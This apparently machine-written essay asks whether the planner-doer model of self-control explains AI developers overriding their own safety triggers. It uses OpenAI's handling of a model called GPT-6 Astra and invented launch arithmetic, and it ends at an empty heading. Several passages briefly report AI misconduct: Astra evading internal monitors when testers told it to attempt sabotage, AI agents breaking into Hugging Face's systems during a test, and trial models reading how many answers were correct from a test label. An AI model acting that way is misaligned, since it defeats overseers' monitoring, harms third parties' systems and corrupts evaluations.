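# Does the planner-doer model explain why AI developers override their own safety triggers?

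## Safety triggers at AI developers and what counts as overriding one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Most of the large developers have published one. A framework usually centers on a safety trigger, an if-then rule that the developer sets in advance. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before releasing the model, or in some cases before developing it further. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

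A developer writes such a rule while the dangerous ability is still some way off and following the rule requires no sacrifice. That changes when a model is ready to launch and rivals are launching theirs. Economists have long studied people in a similar position. The planner-doer model of Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin treats a person as both a farsighted planner, who makes rules for the future, and a doer, who acts now and cares only about the present. Whether the planner-doer model explains the conduct of AI developers depends on what they do when a trigger applies.

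### From a proposal to common practice

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

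Not all of these contain a full trigger. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) stated conditions for halting both deployment and development of a model. Naver, Amazon and xAI stated them for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere for neither. That comparison is now a year old, and companies revise these texts often. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in 2026. OpenAI has kept its own, writing in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on legal requirements, that it would continue to use its older framework for the most serious risks. For the other developers, METR's list is still a reasonable guide to who states an if-then pause, though some clauses may have changed.

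### How a trigger runs: OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It concerns only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open up a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

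In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can use tools to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) without human help. It must be able to do this at all levels of severity, in many critical real-world systems that are hardened against attack. A model is also Critical if it can invent a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

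OpenAI runs automated tests to measure a model's capabilities. Many of these tests have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the company tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Experts can then follow up with slower investigations, which OpenAI calls deep dives.

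OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on September 3, 2026, illustrates how this works in practice. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one it recalled from its training. The company therefore built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that were still unknown. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another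 12 hours.

None of these scores alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is the kind of target the Critical definition concerns. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that the model met the threshold. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to avoid the trigger, but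 it gave more weight to its own browser and operating-system tests, and the trigger applied.

OpenAI then lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches safeguards to each, and estimates the remaining risk. For Astra, it considered both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorized action on its own. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, encrypted stored copies, added automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI reported that in one set of tests with prompts designed to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

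OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't quantify that standard. Its worked examples of suitable safeguards cover only the High level. Even for that level, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, calls the standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

Somebody therefore has to decide, and at OpenAI leadership does. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In Astra's case, leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released the model after a delay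 in which the company paused part of its training work.

### Four ways it can end

A developer can obey a safety trigger, or get around it by breaching, reinterpreting or amending it. Suppose a developer has a rule that it will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on a virology exam until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's misuse filters. A new model scores 70 percent, and the testers break the filters.

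- The trigger holds: the developer postpones the launch until repaired filters survive a second round of testing.
- Breach: the developer launches on the planned date with the filters still broken.
- Reinterpretation: the developer decides that the exam had too many easy questions, concludes that the model has not really reached the threshold, and launches.
- Amendment: the developer rewrites the rule so that the threshold is 80 percent, and launches.

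Every breach is an override, but a reinterpretation or an amendment is one only if the developer makes it to escape the burden of complying with the trigger. The exam may really have been too easy, and 80 percent may really be the better threshold. In that case the developer is acting on something it has learned about the risk, which is reasonable because it wrote its rules before the models existed. A change is an honest update if the developer would have made it even with no launch waiting.

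Safety frameworks have to allow for changes, and all twelve that METR compared contain some provision for updates. OpenAI plans to review its own at least once a year. Its framework also includes an exception based on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already impose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it acknowledges the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. A developer that uses such an exception and meets its conditions has followed its own rule. Someone who thinks the exception is too generous is objecting to how the company wrote the trigger.

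### Why an honest update is hard to recognize from outside

Sometimes an outsider can check. While it was preparing Astra for release, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and brought in three new ones. Described like that, it sounds like moving the goalposts. But OpenAI gave its reasons. In one of the old tests, for example, some trial versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label in the test software. It also published Astra's results on the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0 percent on one, where the old threshold was 30 percent, and about 11 percent on the other, where it was 90 percent. It fell short of the thresholds on the new tests as well. So the change of tests made no difference to the verdict, and a reader can see that it made none. (The new thresholds are a softer matter. OpenAI describes them as preliminary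 and says that they were difficult to set.)

Most cases provide less evidence. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its report on safeguards, partly because the details could help attackers, and it reserves the right to redact test results. Motives are even harder to determine, because a company could cite "the totality of available evidence" whether it had changed its mind or needed to meet a launch deadline.

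A trigger's wording can also allow more than one honest reading, as OpenAI's halt clause does. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI described stricter security requirements for Astra, let the work that met them continue, and announced that it would revise the framework. On September 28, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for codifying its training practices as in progress. If the August requirements count as "specified" safeguards at a Critical standard, the trigger held. If the clause requires a written standard that outsiders can read and compare with the model, OpenAI seems to have carried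 on without one, and a critic could call that a breach or a convenient reinterpretation. The first reading seems at least as natural, since the clause does not mention publication, but OpenAI's public statements do not rule out the second.

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise its safety framework. OpenAI described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The revision will again raise the question of whether a change is an amendment or an override. A stricter framework would be an amendment. A looser one might be either, and its timing would be some evidence of which. A new threshold is more credible if the developer adopts it between launches, with a finding to support it, than if it appears just as a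 model is about to fail the old one.

### Two assumptions to check

Asking why AI developers override their safety triggers assumes that they do. OpenAI released a model that it had placed at the Critical level, but its rule permits this if the safeguards are sufficient, so the release alone does not prove an override. A clean record does not rule out overrides either, because a company can avoid ever committing a breach by always amending its triggers in time. Counting only breaches could therefore greatly understate how often developers override their triggers, and counting every release above a threshold could greatly overstate it.

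Under OpenAI's written procedure, leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to change the framework, so the people who can override a trigger also approve the rules. The deployment team, meaning the product, engineering and sales staff who prepare and launch a model, has no authority to waive a safeguard or change a threshold. These staff may seem like the myopic doer in the planner-doer model because they work to the launch date. They might influence the outcome earlier on, for instance through the time they leave for testing.

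## How the planner-doer model works

Thaler and Shefrin built their model to explain how households save and why people sometimes prefer fewer choices. Thaler (2018), in *From Cashews to Nudges*, traces the second question to a dinner party for fellow graduate students. The guests quickly ate half a bowl of cashews, so Thaler hid the rest in the pantry. They thanked him because they did not trust themselves to stop. Standard economic theory has trouble explaining their gratitude, because it assumes that people can stop eating when they have had enough.

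The economist Robert Strotz had described part of the problem in 1956. In his model, people give extra weight to the present, so they make plans and then abandon them. Someone aged 30 plans to start saving at 35, but at 35 prefers to go on spending. This change in a person's preferred plan, without any new information, is called time inconsistency. In their working paper *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) objected that economists had left out self-control. People often resist temptation, and resisting takes effort.

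The published version, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981), kept the title and the main idea. Strotz's conflict is between a present self and a future self, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017) that the planner and the doer exist at the same time. For example, a person reaching for another cashew already wishes the bowl were gone.

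### One planner and a series of doers

The model divides a life into periods. Each period has its own doer, who decides how much to consume and cares only about that period. A single planner lasts for the whole life and cares about all the doers.

The doer in period t gets utility Zₜ from consuming an amount cₜ. In the simplest form of the model, the planner wants to maximize the sum of these utilities, Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ and so on. The budget constraint is that total consumption over a lifetime cannot exceed total income, so consuming more in one period leaves less for the others. To simplify the arithmetic, Shefrin and Thaler (1988), in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis*, assume that the interest rate is zero and that the person can borrow freely against later income.

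As an invented example, suppose someone will earn 90 over three periods, and each extra unit they spend in a period brings less pleasure than the one before. The planner wants to spend 30 in each period. The first doer wants to spend all 90 and can borrow to do it, which would leave nothing for the other two doers.

The planner can restrain the doer by adjusting a second quantity, θₜ, which Thaler and Shefrin called the preference modification parameter. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, calls it willpower. Without willpower, more consumption always gives the doer more utility. As θₜ rises, the doer stops wanting more at a lower level of consumption. To hold consumption at 30, the planner raises θₜ until the slope ∂Zₜ/∂cₜ falls to zero at 30 units, so that the doer wants no more.

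But willpower also lowers the doer's utility, and the planner's utility is the sum of the doers' utilities. Every bit of restraint therefore has a downside for the planner, who will usually stop short of the ideal. In the example, the planner might let the first doer have 40, because cutting that to 30 would spoil more pleasure than it saved for later. The model thus explains the amount of self-control, whereas Strotz had taken the strength of the bias toward the present as given.

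Shefrin's current version of the model adds a third quantity, mₜ, for the amount of temptation the doer faces. Money in a current account tempts people more than the same sum in a pension fund, so leaving it unspent takes more willpower. The same reasoning would explain why developers find it easier to write a safety trigger than to obey it.

In the planner-doer model, people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Shefrin and Thaler said in 1988 that they did not believe individuals literally contain planners and doers, although they noted a rough match with two parts of the brain, the prefrontal cortex and the limbic system.

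### A launch decision in numbers

An AI developer's choice can take the same form. For example, a model reaches a safety trigger before its safeguards are ready. The figures that follow are invented and are in arbitrary units of value to the developer. Launching now earns 100 but carries a 5 percent chance of a later loss of 4,000. Waiting for the safeguards removes that risk but earns 70, because the revenue starts later.

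The planner counts the later loss in full. Five percent of 4,000 is 200, so launching is worth 100 − 200 = −100. Waiting is worth 70, so the planner waits.

Suppose the doer counts only a tenth of the later loss. Launching is then worth 100 − 20 = 80, which is more than 70, so the doer launches. The planner and the doer have the same facts and agree on the 5 percent. They differ only in how much weight they give to what happens later.

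The doer in this example is more farsighted than the one in the 1981 model, which ignores the future completely and would compare 100 with 70. A doer who gives the future a tenth of its weight is closer to the rival beta-delta model, in which a single person multiplies everything after the present by a fraction called beta (here 0.1). The example's numbers can therefore be explained without two selves. The planner-doer model adds the claims that the planner still wants to wait at the moment of launch and that holding the doer back has a downside. Economists have adopted the beta-delta model more widely, which Thaler attributes partly to its being easier to apply to new problems.

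### The planner's tools

The planner can try to influence the doer's decision by monitoring the doer or by changing the doer's preferences or incentives. These methods all leave the doer with discretion. The planner can instead take the decision away by imposing a rule that removes options.

**Changing preferences.** Within a person, the planner changes the doer's preferences mainly through guilt, which Thaler compares to a tax on consumption because it makes each bite less enjoyable. In the launch example, guilt worth more than 10 would make the doer wait. The doer would also wait if it counted more than 15 percent of the later loss, because launching would then be worth less than 70. Training or a vivid description of the loss might persuade the doer to count that much, but the planner would have to repeat the effort with every new doer.

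**Monitoring.** Companies keep accounts partly so that owners can see what managers spend. Thaler argues that households do something similar when they set budgets for food, rent and entertainment. Records make guilt and penalties more effective, because a doer who expects nobody to notice has less reason to hold back. If the planner finds out about only half of all launches without safeguards, a penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect as if the planner found out about all of them.

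A penalty of more than 10 for launching without safeguards would reverse the doer's choice. With a penalty of 15, for instance, launching is worth 65 and waiting is worth 70. A bonus of more than 10 for waiting would do the same.

But the penalty has to arrive soon. If it comes next year and the doer counts only a tenth of it, it must exceed 100. Drinking already does serious harm, but most of it comes later. The drug Antabuse adds a penalty that comes the same evening, by making people ill if they drink alcohol.

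**Rules.** The planner's last tool is to take options away. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Savers have used Christmas clubs, accounts that commit them to saving for the holiday, even though these paid poor interest. The planner can set stricter rules for stronger temptations. Thaler put the cashews in the pantry, but says he might have had to flush more tempting nuts down the toilet.

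Some limits come from outside, such as a bank's refusal to lend more. Others are only a person's own habits, such as the old rule against dipping into capital. Shefrin notes that people cannot enforce every habit of this kind, and the Academy describes self-imposed rules as imperfect constraints. A safety trigger in a voluntary framework is closer to the rule about capital than to the bank's refusal, because the developer that wrote the trigger can change it.

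### Why a rule can beat discretion

A rule applies even when an exception would make sense, and a planner with perfect, effortless control over the doer would never need one. Shefrin and Thaler (1988) describe the rules people use as second-best by nature. Rules become attractive because control takes effort. The planner has to restrain the doer again each time temptation returns, while a rule that holds makes that repeated effort unnecessary.

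In the launch example, suppose inspection shows that some launches are harmless, so launching them at once is worth 100. The rest carry the 5 percent risk. Under discretion, the planner allows the harmless launches and stops the dangerous ones, but stopping each one takes effort and argument, which reduce the value of waiting from 70 to 60. Under a strict rule, every launch waits and is worth 70.

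If one launch in ten is harmless, ten launches bring 700 under the rule and 640 under discretion. If four in ten are harmless, the rule still brings 700 but discretion brings 760. The two are equal when a quarter of launches are harmless. Discretion matches the rule at a lower share when restraint takes less effort, and at a higher share when temptation is stronger.

Pensions test this reasoning. Someone with perfect self-control who has to put an extra $100 into a pension should save $100 less elsewhere, because they were already saving the right amount. In the planner-doer model, total saving rises, because saving through a pension takes no willpower. Shefrin and Thaler found that most published estimates of how much other saving falls for each dollar of pension saving were close to zero, and said that estimates near a dollar would have counted against the model. The Royal Swedish Academy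 of Sciences cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues as further support. These findings are good evidence that mandatory saving adds to total saving, but weaker evidence that willpower takes effort, because people who never look at their pension statements would produce the same result.

### A model borrowed from the firm

The tools sound like management techniques because Thaler and Shefrin drew them from the study of how firms are managed. In their 1977 abstract, they describe the project as "modeling man as an organization" and say that the comparison let them draw on the theory of agency. The paper cites Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who had analyzed the conflict between a firm's owners and its managers. By 1981, Thaler and Shefrin were calling the conflict inside a person fundamentally similar to the one between owners and managers, and arguing that people and firms use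 the same techniques to contain it.

Thaler's lecture compares a person to a firm. The planner is the boss, or principal, and the doer is the worker, or agent. A person's commitments correspond to a firm's rules, and guilt corresponds to a firm's incentives. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, noted that economics more broadly had also revised its view of firms before its view of individuals. Textbooks had treated both the consumer and the business owner as a single person, and theorists had begun to question this for boards of directors a couple of decades earlier.

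Applying the model to an AI developer therefore returns the analogy to organizations, where it came from. In some ways the model fits a company better than a person, because a company really does contain different people with different jobs, and its monitoring, penalties and rules are actual procedures. Guilt is harder to apply, since a company feels none, although its employees may.

Applying the planner-doer model back to companies also creates a difficulty, because managers can act against owners' wishes simply by wanting different things, without being shortsighted. A product manager who gives the later loss full weight, but launches anyway because someone else will bear it, has an agency problem with the company and is not a doer. Agency theory alone can explain that launch. The planner-doer model explains an override only if someone neglects later costs that they themselves would want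 to count in a calmer moment.

### What later versions changed

Thaler and Shefrin did not specify how the conflict between planner and doer ends on a particular day. Economists have since proposed different answers, and what an override would mean depends on which answer is used.

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) makes the planner the stronger party. In each period, a long-run self (the planner) moves first and decides how much self-control to use. A short-run self (the doer) then takes the action it likes best, given that choice. Both selves have the same preferences about the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Because the long-run self can foresee the short-run self's response, the model reduces to a single decision problem, which is to choose the action with the highest long-term value after subtracting the utility lost in getting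 the short-run self to take it. Under one of the paper's main assumptions, that loss depends only on how good the chosen action and the best forgone option look to the short-run self.

A planner of this kind sometimes gives in deliberately. If the cost of restraint in the launch example equals the pleasure the short-run self gives up, that cost is 30, because the short-run self ignores the future and compares 100 with 70. The long-run self gains 170 by waiting (70 instead of −100), which is more than 30, so it waits. If the chance of the 4,000 loss is 1 percent instead of 5, launching is worth 60 to the long-run self and waiting is worth 70. Waiting is still better, but only by 10, which is less than the cost of restraint. The long-run self therefore lets the launch go ahead, though it still thinks launching is a mistake.

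Fudenberg and Levine also argue that self-control gets disproportionately harder as more of it is needed. They base this on experiments in which people resisted temptation less well while busy with another mental task. A planner who can manage one temptation may therefore find managing two at once more than twice as hard.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* (2002), Bénabou and Pycia treat the outcome as a matter of chance. The planner and the doer each spend resources to get their way, like interest groups lobbying a government. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and each spends more when it has more at stake. In equilibrium, the doer's chance of winning is its stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

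In the original launch example, the doer stands to gain 10 and the planner stands to lose 170. The doer's chance of winning is its share of the combined stakes, which is 10 out of 180, or about 6 percent. If the chance of loss is instead 1 percent, a doer who counts only a tenth of that chance values launching at 96 and waiting at 70, so its stake is 26. The planner's stake is 10, so the doer wins about 72 percent of the time.

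| | 5% chance of the loss | 1% chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the planner: launch, wait | −100, 70 | 60, 70 |
| Value to a doer who counts a tenth of the loss: launch, wait | 80, 70 | 96, 70 |
| Fudenberg and Levine | Planner pays 30 to gain 170 and waits | Planner would pay 30 to gain 10, so launches |
| Bénabou and Pycia | Launch in about 6% of cases | Launch in about 72% of cases |

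In both versions, overrides should be most common when the planner has a real but weak case for waiting. Fudenberg and Levine's planner consents to every override, whereas Bénabou and Pycia's loses a struggle with the doer. Bénabou and Pycia also allow for cues that make a temptation more vivid. If a cue triples the doer's pull, the odds of giving in triple too. In the original example, that raises the doer's chance of winning from about 6 percent to 15 percent, even though nobody's view of the risks has changed.

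Both versions give the planner all the relevant facts. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) drops that assumption. It models the planner and doer as two systems in the brain. The doer knows how valuable consumption is today, but the planner, which sets the rules, can't tell a real need from an ordinary craving. A flat ban would also block consumption that meets a real need, and asking the doer would be useless because it would always report a real need.

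Brocas and Carrillo's working paper solves this by having the planner set a rule for the doer, "work more today if you want to consume more today". A doer with an ordinary craving won't think the extra work worthwhile, so the rule separates the two cases without the planner having to know which is which. If the problem is instead that some rewards have an exaggerated pull on the doer, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

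A safety trigger resembles this conditional rule because it allows release only if the developer does extra work on safeguards. The comparison is useful because the people closest to a new model often know most about it, including whether an alarming test score reflects a real ability. But the rule works only if the planner can observe the extra work. If the doer can also exaggerate how good the safeguards are, the planner lacks reliable information about them too.

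### Four predictions for AI developers

Almost any override looks shortsighted if something later goes wrong, so calling a launch shortsighted explains little. The model is more useful for what it rules out. Four predictions follow from it, and other explanations of overrides do not share all of them.

In the planner-doer model, the doer takes the action and enjoys the immediate reward, while the planner, who gets no special benefit from this period over any other, tries to prevent the action. If the model applies to an AI company, the people pushing to launch without safeguards should be those whose rewards arrive with the launch, and the people who wrote the rule should resist, or at least give way reluctantly. If the people who wrote the rule are the keenest to escape it, the two roles have merged. Strotz's model would then be the better description, since it allows the same executives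 to be planners when they write the rule and doers when the launch arrives.

While a launch is still far off, the planners who write an AI developer's rules should also seek commitments that are hard to reverse. The timing matters because, in Fudenberg and Levine's model, a short-run self has no interest in later periods, so the long-run self can limit choices in those periods with almost no resistance. In their savings example, a person who decides at the bank how much cash to take out, before reaching the shops, saves exactly as much as someone with no self-control problem.

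This second prediction is not secure. Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out in *Intertemporal Choice* that people who favor the present do not necessarily want to commit themselves. Some fail to foresee that they will give in. Others foresee it but think a rigid rule would do more harm than the occasional lapse. A developer that writes loose rules might therefore still have a planner-doer problem. Strict rules are not clear evidence of one either, because a company may adopt them to reassure customers or governments.

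If the planner-doer model is right, developers should override their triggers even without rivals, though competition may add to the temptation. In the launch example, a developer alone in its market would still earn 100 by launching now and 70 by waiting, and its doer would still choose to launch. The Academy's review distinguishes this kind of time inconsistency from one that economists have studied in governments, where fully rational policymakers abandon a plan because their constraints have changed. A rival's launch likewise changes a developer's constraints. If developers override their triggers only when a rival is close, competition explains the pattern better than myopia does.

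Finally, the planner should regret the override and restore the rule. The planner's preferences never changed, so the launch that looked worth −100 beforehand still looks like a bad bet afterward, even in the 95 cases out of 100 where the loss doesn't happen. Shefrin finds the same idea in the work of the nineteenth-century economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described people giving in to a present pleasure while knowing they would regret it the next day.

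The planner's regret differs between versions of the model. Bénabou and Pycia's planner regrets the launch itself. Fudenberg and Levine's planner may think that giving in was the best available choice on the day, and regret only that restraint was so hard. Both planners would want the old rule back, preferably in a form that is easier to enforce. A developer that overrides a trigger, expresses no regret and makes the looser rule permanent does not fit this prediction. It may have learned something about the risk, or it may never have wanted the original rule as much as it said.

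## Who plays planner and doer inside an AI developer

The planner-doer model predicts that the people who wrote a safety trigger (the planners) will resist those who want to launch without safeguards (the doers). But most of the companies' own procedures give both roles largely to the same few executives, rather than making leadership the planner and the deployment team the doer, as one might expect.

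### Who tests, who advises and who decides

At Anthropic, in-house experts test the company's models and draft a Risk Report, an assessment of how dangerous the models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Other employees comment on the draft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, only after deciding. But if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

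At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes decisions after the Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendation. The same executives control how much staff time and money go into the framework, so they influence the quality of the advice as well as the response to it. Employees can ask OpenAI for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material, but they may not know who made the recommendation. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 news article, OpenAI's framework did not identify the group's members.

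Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk do most of the work. They decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards. Once safeguards are in place, either can approve the model or ask for more work, although another clause requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer and is also responsible for updating the framework.

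The planner and doer are harder to identify at Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and names no person or body. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a DeepMind Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that advises on long-term risks. A commentary by a member of the research organization GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still doesn't make clear who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

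| Developer | Who tests | Who advises | Who approves a release | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board, which can reverse the decision |
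| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, outsiders as needed | Council of senior managers and directors, on long-term risks | Launch Review forum | Not stated |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines, sometimes outsiders | Research and product teams, other reviewers | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board, which oversees compliance |

### The same executives in both roles

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for revenue, approve launches and take part in changing the rules. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to go public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A chief executive therefore has reasons to launch a model to show investors growth,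 and reasons to hold it back to reassure governments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar mix of duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports of violations. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer. It makes sense to choose someone so senior, since other executives could ignore a junior official, but a co-founder also has a great deal to gain from the company's growth.

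When the same person writes the safety rule and is tempted to launch, Strotz's model fits better than Thaler and Shefrin's, because there is no separate planner to restrain the doer.

The board is the closest thing to a separate planner, since it oversees many launches and prepares none of them. When OpenAI formed its board's safety committee in 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. The change gave the committee more distance from the launch decision. But directors depend heavily on executives for information, and Anthropic's board normally learns of a decision after the executives have made it. By then, the board can penalize a bad decision but may be too late to prevent it.

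Anthropic considers senior leaders a possible source of risk. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on model use. Under those controls, the chief executive could still approve a release.

### Managers who want something else

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm* explains how a company can act against its owners' interests even if everyone in it is farsighted. A founder who owns the whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar. If the founder sells 80 percent of the shares, the same dollar of spending costs the founder only 20 cents, so the founder has more reason to spend it.

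Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this conflict into three parts. Owners spend money on monitoring managers. Managers spend money on bonding, which means reassuring owners, for instance by accepting limits on what managers may do. The harm that remains despite both is the residual loss. In an AI company, capability tests are partly a form of monitoring, and a published trigger can be a form of bonding.

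In the invented launch from the previous section, launching is worth −100 to the company (100 now, less a 5 percent chance of losing 4,000) and waiting is worth 70. Suppose a product manager receives 1 percent of what the launch earns and expects to leave before any loss occurs. Launching is worth 1 to the manager and waiting 0.7, so the manager wants to launch. If the manager had to keep a 1 percent stake until the risk had passed, launching would be worth −1, and the manager would wait. The manager gives the future its full weight in both cases, so the difference in pay alone explains the change.

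Agency theory also assumes that the owners want the safer choice, which may be false. If the developer can lose only 500 before it goes bankrupt, the public bears the other 3,500 of the loss. Launching is then worth 100 − 25 = 75 to the owners, so they prefer it to waiting, and a manager who launches is serving them well. This kind of override happens because the people in danger had no part in the decision, not because the doer is shortsighted or the manager disloyal. Anthropic's Trust might represent those people, but the company's policy requires the Trust to approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role.

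### Why measured work crowds out safety work

In 1991, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom extended agency theory to employees with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally between launch work and safety testing, and the value to the company is the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other, or 20 × 20 = 400. The company can easily see whether a launch is on time, but not whether someone has looked hard enough for dangers, so it pays a bonus for launch work. The engineer now works 50 hours but spends 45 of them on the launch. Despite the longer week, the value falls to 45 × 5 = 225, so the company would have done better to pay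 a flat salary.

The same thing can happen within safety work, where it is much easier to see whether a team has met a deadline than how good its tests are. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, and changed this to six months in 2024. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

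Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested separating the jobs as another remedy. If some employees do only the measurable work and others only the hard-to-measure work, the company can offer the first group bonuses without distracting the second. This is an argument for a safety team that does not also have to ship products.

That argument bears on a dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and planned how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that a spokesperson said the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The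 Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin had first repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later wrote that this had been a mistake.

Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Whether this weakens the work depends on their other duties. If they also have product deadlines, risk assessment will suffer, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. If they do only safety work and answer to Jain, the separation remains despite the reorganization. About a month after the change, OpenAI still decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But one decision about a prominent model is limited evidence, because neglect would be more likely to show in less visible work.

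### Short horizons at the top

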